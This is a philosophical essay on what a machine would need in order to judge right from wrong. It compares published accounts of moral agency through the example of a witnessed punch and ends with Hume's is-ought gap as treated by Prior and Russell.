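# What a machine would need in order to think morally

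## What does it mean for a machine to think morally?

Machine ethics is a field between philosophy and computer science. People who work in it ask whether a machine could tell right from wrong, how engineers might build one that does, and whether they should. These questions depend on an older one about what anyone, human or not, must have before they can think that an act is wrong. Philosophers have mostly asked this about human beings. But an adult knows many facts, learned rules as a child, winces when somebody gets hurt, and cares a lot about some people. Because she has all of these at once, it is hard to say which of them she needs in order to judge that a punch was wrong.

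The question is easier to handle if we imagine a machine that has general intelligence and knows the facts of physics, medicine, history and psychology, but has no upbringing, no moral experience and no training to give moral answers. We can call this the untrained machine. We then add one thing at a time and ask, after each addition, whether the machine can reason about right and wrong. A building block is anything it needs for this but cannot work out from what it already has.

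The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *The Structure of Moral Thinking*, uses much the same method on an imaginary being. At first she merely undergoes experiences such as comfort, boredom and anxiety. Then she begins to judge some of them good and others bad, and later discovers that she can act to get more of the good ones. She realizes only at the end that other people have experiences and evaluations like hers. The untrained machine starts at the opposite end, with the facts about everybody's experiences but, so far, no experiences of its own.

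There is a complication. Some facts are facts about what people think, so the untrained machine can know that most people condemn hitting, much as an atheist anthropologist can know exactly what a religion forbids. Reporting an opinion is different from having one. A moral judgement, in the sense that matters here, is a verdict that something is right, wrong, good, bad or owed, and the agent holds that verdict as its own. (Today's language models are poor stand-ins for the untrained machine, because they learned from enormous amounts of human writing, moral argument included.)

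### Behaving, judging, acting and answering for it

Don Howard complains in *Can Machines Become Moral?* (Big Questions Online) that people who ask the question often mean different things. People confuse at least four questions: whether a machine behaves acceptably, whether it judges morally, whether it acts on its judgement, and whether it is responsible for the act.

Behaving acceptably, making moral judgements and being morally responsible are different things, as ordinary cases show. A lift that reopens its doors when they touch a passenger's arm behaves acceptably, but nobody thinks it has a view about injury. Someone who keeps a wallet they found, knowing that this is wrong, has made a moral judgement and failed to act on it. A six-year-old can judge that hitting is wrong, and may even hold back because of it, but no court would try her for hitting someone. In the discussion below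 Howard's essay, a computer scientist asked what it could mean to punish a self-driving car, since if we lock up one Tesla for its mistake, the owner can buy an identical one. Howard, who had mainly been asking about behaviour, replied that talk of holding machines responsible makes no sense until people are willing to give them something like human status.

Researchers who test language models have begun to draw similar distinctions. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), which classifies the skills such tests measure, lists moral judgement separately from moral motivation and from carrying out a moral decision despite fear, risk or opposition. It defines moral motivation as consistency between a model's stated principles and its outputs. It defines judgement rather thinly, as how well a model maps a situation to an appropriate moral label. The untrained machine might do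 that quite well just by predicting which label people would choose.

The question of what the untrained machine lacks is about judgement. Responsibility can be left for later, and so can action, unless judgement itself involves motivation. Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong thereby has some motivation, however slight, not to do it. If they are right, a machine that called the punch wrong but had no inclination against punching would not have made a moral judgement, and whatever supplies that inclination would be one of the building blocks.

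The gap between behaving and judging resembles the gap between moral performance and moral competence, which Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, recently wrote about in *Nature* with researchers from Google DeepMind. May explains in UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, that performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, while competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. If someone lies to their spouse, for example, it matters morally that the lie protects a surprise party, but not that today is Monday. A competent judge changes her verdict because of the party and ignores the weekday, whereas a mere performer may have got the usual cases right for reasons that have nothing to do with either.

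A model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning with no stable commitments beneath it, and from the outside this can look the same as thinking morally. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes this as the "facsimile problem", an idea it credits to Haas and colleagues. Our habit of perceiving a mind behind fluent text makes the problem worse. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) propose calling this habit "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They claim that the impression of a mind can be stronger than the evidence supports, not that it is always mistaken.

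*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines "competence" differently, as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. Read literally, this definition would count the lift as competent. But the paper's tests are much closer to May's idea, since they measure whether a model identifies the morally relevant features of a case, how it weighs them, and whether it notices that it needs more information.

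Even May's competence may fall short of moral judgement. A machine that outputs "wrong" precisely because the punch caused pain for no good reason has responded to the right consideration, but the verdict could be its own or just the final state of a well-designed detector. Much of the disagreement about feelings and valuing is over which it is.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, made the best-known attempt to place machines on a moral scale. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* begins with ethical-impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them. His example is a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan give an example with a bad consequence, a kettle that burns your hand, though they remark that it is odd to call a kettle an "agent".

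Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design. A cash machine pays out the correct sum because its designers hard-coded it to. Its behaviour is consistent with honesty, but nothing in the machine represents honesty.

Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information about many kinds of situation, decide what to do, and reasonably resolve conflicts between principles. Formosa and Ryan describe a simple candidate, a self-driving car that, when a crash is unavoidable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the fewest, on the grounds that this maximises total happiness and is therefore the right thing to do. They think engineers could probably build a crude version already.

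Full ethical agents also make ethical judgements, and they have consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Moor's example is a normal adult human being. No existing machine clearly qualifies, but Commander Data, the fictional android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, is roughly what Moor has in mind. Howard uses Data as an example of a robot that might one day deserve equal moral standing.

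On this scale, moral thinking can begin with explicit agents. Moor says that they act from ethics, whereas a cash machine only acts according to it. But an explicit agent does not necessarily think morally. In an earlier version of the argument, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) wrote more cautiously that an explicit agent has general principles "or at least" acts as if it had them, and that the line between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree.

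The car shows why the caution is needed. Suppose an insurer orders software that steers towards the lane with fewer pedestrians, to keep its payouts down. Its code could be identical to the code written by Formosa and Ryan's engineers, who think maximising happiness is right. Only the engineers would then have had that moral thought, and the car would just have been counting people. For the car itself to think morally, the rightness of the outcome would have to affect how it reasons, for instance by letting it notice that counting people is sometimes the wrong way to decide.

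Philosophers disagree about both ends of Moor's scale. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that the weaker agents are not agents at all. According to Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004, two years before Moor set out the scale, that an artefact can be a moral agent without consciousness or free will. If they are right, a machine can be a moral agent without reaching Moor's top category. Part of the difficulty is that this category combines several features. Free will may well matter for blame and punishment but not for whether someone can see that a punch was wrong. Formosa and Ryan add that an explicit agent with fully general abilities would be functionally equivalent to a full one, in which case watching its behaviour could not settle which of a full agent's extra features judgement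 requires.

Moor doubts that consciousness is necessary for doing ethics. He points out that a chess computer plays well without being conscious, because it gets adequate information about the game and processes it properly. This seems right as a point about performance. The analogy is weaker for the untrained machine, which hasn't been told anything comparable to what counts as winning in chess and may or may not be able to find out. The untrained machine starts as an ethical-impact agent, since whatever it does will help or harm someone, and the question is what would turn it into an explicit ethical agent.

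### One punch, four candidate ingredients

Suppose the untrained machine watches one man hit another in the street. Four ingredients could change how it interprets the scene: factual knowledge, moral concepts and beliefs, feelings, and valuing.

The machine can already estimate the force of the blow and the damage to the jaw. It can infer that the man on the ground is in pain and that the other man was angry and meant to hurt him. It knows that a court would probably call this assault and that most passers-by disapprove. Any of these facts might bear on a verdict, and a different fact could reverse it. For example, a hard slap on the back looks much like an attack until we learn that the man was choking. The machine now has a very good description of what happened, but philosophers disagree about whether a good enough description already yields a verdict.

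With the concept of wrongness, the machine could ask whether people are right to condemn the punch, and not only whether they do condemn it. A moral belief, such as the belief that hurting someone without good reason is wrong, would let it answer. A thinker might have the concept without any such belief, understanding what "wrong" means but having no idea which acts are wrong.

If the machine had feelings, it would feel something when the fist landed, perhaps distress. Moor thinks robots might manage without this. Engineers could give them a theory of human needs and a list of behavioural signs to watch for, and the robots could use these to infer people's emotions. A robot would then know that the man is in pain, which the untrained machine knows anyway, but it would not feel distress about his pain. The dispute is over whether a moral judge needs to feel that distress.

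To value something is to treat it as important, in a way that guides attention, choice and response. A machine that valued the man's welfare would look at his jaw before it looked at the traffic, and would treat his pain as a reason to act. Merely believing that his family cares about him is different from valuing his welfare. Feeling and valuing usually go together in people, but either can occur without the other. A bang can startle someone who doesn't care about the thing that exploded, and a night nurse can keep checking on a patient while feeling little except tiredness. McGinn's imaginary being has feelings for a while before she evaluates any of them.

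Sentimentalists and moral rationalists disagree about which of these ingredients makes a judgement moral. Sentimentalists hold that moral judgements consist in emotions or depend on them, so a machine with no emotional response to the punch could at most use the word "wrong" the way other people use it. Moral rationalists hold that moral judgements are products of reason and that a being could make them without emotion. On their view, the machine could in principle reason its way to "that was wrong" while feeling nothing, although it might need some principle to start from.

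### Necessary, human-typical or merely convenient

The claim that a moral machine "needs" some ingredient is ambiguous. It may mean that no moral thinker could lack the ingredient. It may mean only that humans typically use it when they think morally. Or it may mean only that it is the easiest thing for engineers to build.

Unlike many writers, McGinn distinguishes how human beings think morally from how else it might be possible to. He set out to describe the human case, in which people arrive at morality through prudence. We learn to look after ourselves, then extend the same treatment to others by imagining ourselves in their place, as the Golden Rule recommends. He concedes that a being could in principle skip prudence and go straight from "he will suffer" to "I ought to prevent it". Moor makes a similar point about temptation. People often have to overcome a weak or selfish nature to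 do right, but this struggle need not be part of morality, since engineers could build a robot with no such nature to overcome, more like an angel than like us.

The ethics that is easiest to build can also mislead us about what moral thinking is. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot*, judges that engineers can build a robot that follows consequentialist ethics, choosing acts by their outcomes, but that it is much harder to see how to build one around duties or virtues. This is useful to engineers, but it is no evidence that moral thinking consists in comparing outcomes. Howard also notes that calculating outcomes becomes intractable in all but the simplest cases. Ideas about how to build moral machines also change. According to *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), until recently many people expected moral understanding in machines to require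 a hand-programmed moral theory, values learned from people's choices, or some functional equivalent of human moral learning. These were guesses about engineering, and they could all have been wrong without showing anything about what moral thought requires.

Evidence from humans can refute the claim that an ingredient is necessary for moral thought more easily than it can support that claim. One person who has never had the ingredient and still makes genuine moral judgements is enough to show that it is not necessary. Finding that people who lack it judge badly is much weaker evidence that it is necessary, because this may only show how human minds happen to work. For example, a psychologist who finds that emotions drive people's moral verdicts would need a further argument to extend that finding to an untrained machine.

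## Which complete sets of building blocks have been proposed?

Several authors have tried to list everything that moral thought or moral agency requires. Their lists run from two items to seven, and few items appear under the same name in more than one list. The lists differ partly because the authors disagree and partly because they had different aims. One wanted to describe how people think when they think morally, another to say what any moral agent must be capable of, and others to tell engineers what a robot will need to work in a hospital or look after old people at home. An item can be indispensable for one of these purposes and irrelevant to another, so before we give the untrained machine anything from a list, we should check what its author says it is needed for.

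### Building outward from one's own good and bad states

McGinn proposes three building blocks: evaluation, practicality and equality. He claims that each is necessary for moral reasoning and that together they are sufficient. His imaginary being acquires them one at a time. Evaluation begins when she sorts her psychological states, such as elation, annoyance and even ignorance, into good and bad. She is still passive at this point, because she can judge her states but doesn't yet know that she can change them.

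Practicality, which McGinn also calls prudence, is learning which actions bring about or prevent good and bad experiences. Someone who learns that eating makes her pleasantly full and that staying indoors keeps her from getting cold can think that she ought to stay in. Practicality adds no values, since staying in is worth doing only if being cold is bad.

Other people make no moral difference to her at first. They are just things in her surroundings that can make her warmer or colder, and McGinn thinks that nothing in her reasoning so far could lead her to morality. She needs to recognize that other people, like her, have emotions, evaluate those emotions and act on their evaluations. McGinn calls this equality, meaning that other people are equal to her as sources of reasons for action. Her reasons can now conflict, because what suits her may hurt somebody else. She could also judge, perhaps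 truly, that the others are not her equals. Their states would give her weaker reasons than her own do if they were mere insects compared with her, and stronger ones if they were gods.

McGinn considers whether a being who did not evaluate her own feelings could rely on someone else's approval instead. She might count an emotion as good because God or her family approved of it. He replies that we would then have to ask why they approve of it, and the obvious answer is that it was already good. Also, someone who hates being bored will not change her mind on hearing that her family thinks boredom is fine. A being who was neutral about everything she felt would have no reason to prefer one state to another, and so no basis for prudence or morality.

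This seems to count against the untrained machine, which knows what McGinn's being discovers last but has no states of its own that it judges good or bad. It therefore can't reason that the man's pain matters just as its own does. But McGinn's claim of necessity is weaker than it sounds. He admits that a thinker could in principle skip prudence, so judging one's own states might be unnecessary too. Perhaps a machine with nothing to fear for itself could judge directly that the man's pain was bad. McGinn's remarks about neutrality suggest he would doubt this, but they concern beings who have emotions and don't mind them, which is not the machine's situation.

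*Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents* (Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues, 2016) proposes a robot whose morality grows out of values it has because of its body. The robot has a simulated physiology, with hormones and internal variables that matter to its functioning. Balkenius and colleagues have little hope for rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. A robot can obey "do not injure a human being" only if it understands the rule, foresees the consequences of its actions and perceives the situation correctly, and the rule itself supplies none of these abilities.

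They work with a single scene, which is very nearly our punch in the street. Agent 1 hits Agent 2, Agent 2 cries out, and a robot is watching. At a minimum, they think, the robot should feel an appropriate emotion such as anger or compassion, see that Agent 1 is responsible, and be inclined to step in. They argue that this takes seven competences:

- Bodily grounding gives the robot states that are good or bad for it, so that it has something of its own to judge by.
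- Development means that it grows up among people, faster than a child does, and takes over their values and reactions.
- Social emotions such as shame and pride let it anticipate blame and praise. To have them it must also be able to read reactions, such as the pain in Agent 2's face and voice.
- Observational learning lets it find out from the cry that hitting is bad, much as if it had thrown the punch itself.
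- Causal perception lets it see, from the way the two bodies move, that Agent 1 caused the harm.
- Learning consequences means remembering which action led to which outcome. The robot can then start from an outcome it wants and look for an action that will bring it about.
- Understanding goals lets it infer what Agent 2 was trying to do, such as reach a door, and so what would help or hinder.

They take their model of emotion from a theory that Rolls proposed in 1990. An emotion is a set of four numbers, none of them below zero. Hope is the expectation of something good and fear the expectation of something bad. Relief follows when something bad fails to happen, and frustration when something good does. We can write the robot's state as

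E = ⟨hope, fear, relief, frustration⟩

and its overall valence, with weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1, as

V(E) = hope − fear + relief − frustration.

(In defining the space Balkenius and colleagues put frustration third, but their weights only make sense if relief is third.) A further equation governs what happens when an expectation meets the facts:

valence of the next state = valence of the actual outcome − valence of the expected one.

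Suppose Agent 1 raises his fist, and the robot's state is ⟨0.1, 0.8, 0, 0⟩, a little hope and a lot of fear. Its valence is 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7. Agent 1 then lowers his arm and walks away. Nothing good or bad has happened, so the outcome has a valence of 0, and the robot's next state has a valence of 0 − (−0.7) = 0.7. Relief of 0.7 with zeros everywhere else would fit, but so would other states with the same valence, because the equation doesn't determine the particular emotion.

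But if the punch lands and is exactly as bad as the robot feared, the actual and expected valences are both −0.7 and the next state is zero. A robot that saw the punch coming would be in a neutral state just after it landed, which is an odd way for a moral witness to react. The equation measures surprise, which makes sense as a learning signal. Balkenius and colleagues point out its relation to reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from the gap between expected and actual reward. The robot can still attach a low value to hitting even when a particular punch no longer surprises it. As a model of compassion, though, the equation needs something more. It also has trouble with embarrassment, which they class as a negative emotion and trace, in one kind of case, to receiving more praise than expected, because the equation gives a positive state in that case.

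Learning from the cry also leaves a lot open. Balkenius and colleagues concede that the robot might think less of Agent 2 for being a victim, or think more of Agent 2 to compensate, and that both reactions occur. They also concede that their robot, which has no language, would struggle to learn why some communities consider it terrible to fly a flag upside down, because it would have to understand what the flag stands for. What the robot comes to value will also depend on where it spends its early years. If it grew up among people who admire a good punch, it might look forward to being admired for punching someone.

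Even so, they present the seven competences as criteria that a robot must meet to be intrinsically moral, and say that robots designed this way are true moral agents within the scope of their experiences. By "moral" they mean acting consistently with one's own emotional and causal appraisals. They leave it to philosophers to decide whether those appraisals are correct.

### What people expect of a moral partner

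In *Integrating robot ethics and machine morality* (2015), Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, asks which moral capacities people expect of one another. He does not look for the conditions of moral agency, because he finds that proposed criteria such as consciousness, free will or a soul often raise more questions than they answer. He offers the capacities as a framework to guide designers, who may build a robot with only some of them. With the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz, Malle lists five: a system of norms, a moral vocabulary, moral cognition and affect, moral decision making and action, and moral communication. They say that this list does not settle what "true" moral competence is, but they predict that people will treat a robot as a moral agent if they think it has norms and at least one of the other four.

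Norms and vocabulary come first because everything else on the list depends on them. Norms range from the concrete (not eating with your fingers) to the more general (being polite to the elderly) to abstract values (respect). People activate different norms in an office than in a bathroom, and rank them differently. A moral vocabulary has words for norms ("fair", "prohibited"), for violations ("reckless", "thief") and for responses to violations ("blame", "forgiveness"). Malle describes a study by Voiklis and colleagues in which 300 people rated 28 verbs of moral criticism on 12 properties. Two dimensions, how intense the criticism was and whether the critic addressed it to the offender, summed up the ratings. Engineers could therefore start a robot's vocabulary with a few typical verbs for each combination of the two.

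Moral cognition begins with noticing that a norm has been violated, and goes on to blame. Malle and Scheutz give the example of Sharon, who takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. About three quarters of people think she did this intentionally. If we add that she was homeless and needed a shirt, the remaining doubt disappears, and we ask whether her reason justifies it. If we add instead that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room, it was an accident, and we ask whether she could and should have been more careful. A robot that reacted only to "took" and "without paying" would blame her equally in both cases.

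Decision making is a separate capacity from noticing violations. Young children, for example, are often good at noticing when a norm is broken but bad at fitting norms into their own plans. Communication covers criticizing others, justifying one's deliberate acts and excusing one's accidental ones. Malle and Scheutz call it the most socially important part of morality, because people use it to regulate each other's behaviour.

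Malle and Scheutz list affect together with moral cognition, but they find no compelling evidence that moral judgements require affect. They think a robot's lack of emotion will matter little to its judgements if it is as sensitive as people are to severity, cause and intention. The lack of emotion may still matter to people who hear those judgements. A robot that remarked in a flat voice that a man deserved a significant amount of blame for hitting a child in the face could upset a human partner who expects some outrage. Malle and Scheutz say people also want signs that a robot cares about certain outcomes. They see no need to build a special "caring state" for this, since people look for those signs in what the robot does, such as whether it pays attention, sets other things aside and helps.

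This approach is reasonable if the aim is a robot that people can live with, but people's expectations are an unreliable guide to what moral judgement requires, partly because they may differ for robots and humans. Malle reports two experiments, with 316 participants in all, about an agent who can save four people by killing one. Before learning what the agent did, 65 per cent thought it permissible for a human to kill the one person and 78 per cent thought it permissible for a robot. When told that the agent had done so, 49 per cent said that the human had acted wrongly, but only 13 per cent said so of the robot. The participants applied different norms to the two agents, and they might well expect different capacities of them too.

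The untrained machine could already do much of what Malle and Scheutz describe, such as reciting a community's norms, using the word "blame" correctly and working out whether Sharon forgot about the shirt. It is less clear what would make any of those norms its own. Malle distinguishes norms from goals. A goal is a state the agent wants, whereas a norm involves what other people expect and often requires something the agent would rather not do. He suggests that a robot with no selfish desires might not need norms in this full sense, because its designers could give it goals that already conform to them. The machine would then care about the right things only because its designers had decided what those were.

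### Concepts, reasons and the two moral powers

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, addresses the question that Malle avoids. For Semler, a moral agent is a genuine source of moral action, meaning roughly that it can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. This is more than we ask of the untrained machine, since a being might judge without being responsible. Semler discusses four capacities as candidate necessary conditions: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. The article mainly argues that none of them requires phenomenal consciousness.

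Action here means behaviour that beliefs, desires and intentions cause in the right way. Toddlers can act, but Semler thinks they are not moral agents because they lack moral concepts. Using a word correctly may not be enough to have a concept. One proposed test is whether a thinker can recombine concepts freely. For example, someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that dogs are scary. Semler adds that having moral concepts plausibly also requires being able to tell moral norms from conventional ones, as most of us can when we compare hitting a classmate with wearing pyjamas to school.

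Responsiveness to moral reasons has three parts, and Semler illustrates two of them with Aleks, who is choosing a way home. The short path is quicker but would injure a bystander, and the long one would hurt nobody. Aleks must notice that the injury is morally relevant and count it as a reason against the short path. He must also have what Semler calls regulative control, meaning he can change his plans because of the injury and would have chosen differently if the reasons had been different. Someone can have one of these abilities without another. For example, a person may know that causing pain is a reason not to do something and still fail to see pain on someone's face.

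Moral understanding requires more than responding to moral reasons, which someone could do by following a rulebook without grasping why the rules are there. Semler borrows an account of it from the philosopher Hills, who lists six abilities. Suppose the punch was wrong because it hurt someone for no good reason. A machine that understood this could follow someone else's explanation of it and give one in its own words. It could conclude from the reason that the punch was wrong, and supply the reason if told only that the punch was wrong. It could also make both inferences about a similar case, such as a kick, that nobody had explained to it.

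Semler concludes that a robot with these capacities would meet the standards for moral agency even without consciousness, but admits that the argument is not definitive. The robot would also need motivation, which Semler suggests could come from desires that it has but does not feel, such as a desire for other people to be well off.

The list is demanding, but Semler does not say where the machine would get its first moral belief. Semler's example of a nonconscious agent acting for a moral reason already believes that helping a stranger is right and already desires to do what is right. Semler also lists things that a being could know about pain without ever having felt it, including that people in pain want it to stop and that causing pain is bad. The untrained machine certainly knows that they want it to stop. We are trying to establish whether it also knows, or could find out, that causing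 pain is bad. Semler was entitled to take moral knowledge for granted, because Semler's question was whether consciousness is necessary.

The shortest list comes from political philosophy. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) applies to AI the two "moral powers" that John Rawls attributed to citizens in *Political Liberalism*. A person with the first, the capacity for a sense of justice, can understand principles of justice, apply them, and act on them because she wants to, rather than merely conform to them. A person with the second, the capacity for a conception of the good, can form a view of what is worthwhile in her life, pursue it, and revise it. Rawls held that both powers are necessary and together sufficient for a person to count as a full and equal member of society in questions of political justice.

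That is a claim about standing, and it doesn't follow that anyone needs both powers to think that a punch was wrong. Someone with a sense of justice but no ends of her own would have nothing to gain from cooperation and no plans that others could help or hinder, so nobody would owe her a justification for hindering them. But she might still see that the punch was unjust. Someone with plans but no sense of justice would fail to recognize that other people's claims have any force of their own. The sense of justice therefore seems to matter most for moral judgement, while a conception of the good makes someone a person to whom others must justify themselves.

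Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI system could have both powers without being sentient. They don't believe that any current system has these powers, or that the powers will emerge on their own in future models. They expect designers would have to aim for them deliberately. They also think a person exercises the powers over a whole life, and they are not sure that something that exists for only a few minutes could be a person.

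The sense of justice is a capacity to grasp principles and act from them, and does not include any particular principles. In Rawls's well-ordered society, children learn the relevant concepts as part of their education. An untrained machine has had no such education. It could study the same material, but it would still need the "effective desire" in Rawls's definition of the sense of justice, which knowing the material does not obviously provide.

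### Moral agents without minds

Most of these lists include beliefs and desires in some form, but Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, require only that a system be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. An interactive system responds to a stimulus by changing its state, an autonomous one can change its state without a stimulus, and an adaptable one can change the rules by which its state changes.

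A hospital pump that delivers a painkiller might raise the dose when the patient's pulse quickens, lower it at midnight without any prompting, and adjust its dosing rule as it gathers data. To a nurse who sees only the doses and the patient, the pump has all three features. An engineer who reads the code might find one fixed program that specifies how every adjustment happens, and at that level of detail the pump is not adaptable. Floridi and Sanders accept this. They hold that whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning which observable features we use to describe it.

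They then define good and evil by a threshold on those observables. If the threshold is a maximum safe dose, the pump is morally good as long as all its actions stay below it, and morally evil if even one goes over. On this view, animals and organizations can be moral agents too. Semler understandably calls accounts of this kind highly revisionary. Under them, the untrained machine would probably count as a moral agent before we had given it any building blocks.

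Still, the definition serves Floridi and Sanders's purpose quite well. They wanted to separate an agent's morality from its responsibility, so that we could assess what software does without first settling whether it has a mind. Their list fails only as an account of moral judgement. Whoever chose the pump's maximum dose did the thinking about right and wrong, and the pump itself makes no judgement about its doses.

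### Where the lists disagree

The table compares the proposals on the points that matter most for the untrained machine.

| Proposal | What the authors claim for it | Feeling | Caring | Source of moral content | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGinn | Necessary and jointly sufficient for moral reasoning as humans do it | Needed: there must be emotional states to evaluate | Needed, starting with one's own states | Evaluation extended to others by equality | Humans may acquire the items in this order |
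| Balkenius and colleagues | Criteria for an intrinsically moral robot | Emotions needed, but defined by what they do | Needed, rooted in the body | Bodily values and other people's reactions | Nearly everything beyond the bodily values |
| Malle and Scheutz | What people expect of a moral partner; a guide to design | Probably not needed for judgement | Must show in behaviour | The community's norms | Most norms |
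| Semler | Candidate necessary conditions of moral agency | Not needed | Desires, which need not be felt | Taken for granted | Concepts, from examples or definitions |
| Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, after Rawls | Necessary and sufficient for political personhood | Not needed | A desire to act justly, and a good of one's own | Principles of justice | Principles, once the powers are there |
| Floridi and Sanders | Guidelines for counting something as an agent | Not needed | Not needed | A threshold on observable behaviour | The system must be able to change its own rules |

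The disagreement about whether feeling is needed is less simple than the column shows. McGinn clearly thinks it is needed, because his being has to feel boredom or comfort before she can evaluate it. Balkenius and colleagues often mention emotions, but they specify only four numbers and what the robot does with them. A machine could have those and feel nothing. If they would accept such a machine, their position is closer to Semler's than to McGinn's.

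Nearly everyone includes caring, but they disagree about what it is. McGinn thinks it begins with finding some of one's own states good and others bad. Malle would be fairly content with a robot that reliably attends to people and helps them. Semler and Rawls require desires, and Rawls also requires a view of one's own good. Semler drops feeling but keeps desire, so an argument that a machine doesn't need to feel isn't necessarily an argument that it doesn't need to care.

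Malle considers it pointless to program a whole network of norms in advance, because there are too many and they shift with the context. He imagines people raising robots, perhaps alongside children, starting them off with some guiding norms and a few moral words. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar sound more pessimistic, saying that the moral powers will not appear by themselves. The two views are compatible, because a robot might learn its norms from the people around it only after someone had deliberately built it to take norms seriously.

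The hardest disagreement to settle is whether anyone has to supply moral content. Malle and Scheutz take it from the community, Rawls has citizens learn it, and Semler presupposes it. McGinn is the most ambitious, since he hopes to build morality from ingredients that are not themselves moral. Whether he succeeds depends on what equality, the thought that other people "are like me", involves. If it is only a fact about other people, the untrained machine already has it. But McGinn's being also takes that fact to mean that their pain gives her a reason to act. If this is itself a moral belief, he has supplied some moral content.

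## Could a machine work out right and wrong from facts alone?

Suppose the untrained machine knows every fact, about the punch and everything else, that we can state without moral words. If it could work out from these facts that the punch was wrong, it would need no moral building blocks, and every list in the previous section would be too long.

### Hume's gap and Prior's tea-drinkers

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume complained that writers on morality begin by proving that God exists or describing human affairs, then suddenly switch to sentences that all contain an "ought" or an "ought not". He wanted an explanation, because it "seems altogether inconceivable, how this new relation can be a deduction from others". Philosophers now use "Hume's Law" to mean the thesis that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion, or that you can't get an ought from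 an is.

The logician Arthur Prior argued in a 1949 book that moral conclusions don't follow from facts alone. *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics* (Pigden 1989) reconstructs his argument. Suppose I want to prove that I ought to do something from the premise that God commands it. The conclusion doesn't follow until I add that if God commands it, I ought to do it, and that looks like a moral principle. A machine likewise can't get from "the punch caused pain for no good reason" to "the punch was wrong" without a premise that connects them.

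Prior was relying on the idea that we can't get anything out of a valid argument that we haven't put in. This is true of syllogisms, which Pigden thinks Hume probably had in mind, since the conclusion of a valid syllogism contains no terms that are missing from its premises. It isn't true of logic in general, and Prior (1960), in *The Autonomy of Ethics*, turned this against his own earlier view. His best-known example, slightly simplified, begins with a harmless fact:

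- The English often drink tea.
- Therefore, either the English often drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

The argument is valid, because "either A or B" is true whenever A is. If the conclusion is normative, Prior has derived an ought from an is. If we say that it isn't normative, because it is really about tea, then we have to let him use it as a non-normative premise:

- Either the English often drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
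- The English do not often drink tea.
- Therefore, all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This argument is also valid, and its conclusion is certainly normative. So one of Prior's two arguments breaks Hume's Law however we classify the either-or sentence, and both use only the ordinary logic of "or" and "not".

Even so, Prior's discovery would not help the machine. It believes the either-or sentence only because it believes that the English often drink tea. To derive a duty from that sentence, it would have to learn that they don't, and it would then have no reason to believe the sentence. Pigden points out that the first argument would still be valid if we replaced "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs", though nobody thinks we can learn about hedgehogs by studying English tea habits. Hume seems to have noticed something real, though the slogan oversimplifies it.

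### Russell's repair

The philosopher Gillian Russell offers a repair in her book *Barriers to Entailment* (2023), and her article *How to Prove Hume's Law* gives a compact version of the proof. She uses models made of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Each model specifies which worlds are possible, which of them is actual, and what happens in each. It also labels at least one world "superb", meaning that everything in it is as it ought to be. "It ought to be that p" is true in the model if p is true in all the superb worlds.

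In a model with two worlds, a man throws a punch in the actual world and walks away in the other. If only the second world is superb, it is true that he ought not to throw the punch. If instead only the actual world is superb, that becomes false, even though the punch and the pain it causes are the same. Russell calls changing only the set of superb worlds, S, an S-shift. She counts a sentence as normative if, in at least one model, an S-shift can turn it from true to false. "He ought not to throw the punch" is therefore normative, but "the punch caused pain" isn't. This test lets her classify sentences without first agreeing on a list of moral words.

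Her theorem is that

Γ ⊭ φ, unless φ is true in every S-shift of every model of Γ,

where Γ is a set of non-normative premises, φ is a normative conclusion, and ⊭ means "does not entail". The proof is short. Suppose the exception doesn't apply. Then there is a model in which the premises are true, and an S-shift of that model in which the conclusion is false. The premises are not normative, so the shift cannot have made them false. We now have a model with true premises and a false conclusion, which means that the argument is invalid.

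Prior's first argument falls under the exception. Its conclusion is normative because, in a model where the English rarely drink tea, its truth depends on what happens to New Zealanders in the superb worlds. But wherever the premise is true, the conclusion stays true no matter which worlds we call superb. His second argument is not a counterexample because its premises, taken together, are already normative: they can both be true only if, in every superb world, somebody shoots all the New Zealanders.

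The exception also deals with a more interesting problem, which George Mavrodes raised in 1964. Many philosophers accept that if someone ought to do something, she can do it. So if she can't do it, it is not the case that she ought to, which seems to derive a normative conclusion from a plain fact. In his *Comments* on an earlier barrier theorem by Restall and Russell, Vranas (2010) made the related objection that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". Russell accepts that such arguments are valid. If no possible world contains an act, then no superb world does either, so changing which worlds count as superb can't make the act obligatory.

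The untrained machine can derive some normative sentences. It can conclude, for example, that a passer-by on the far side of the city had no duty to catch the attacker's arm, provided that she couldn't have done so. But such conclusions are true whichever worlds are superb, so a saint and a sadist would both have to accept them. Even though the machine knows which worlds are possible and everything that happens in them, it can't work out by logic which ones are superb, and it needs to know that before it can condemn the punch.

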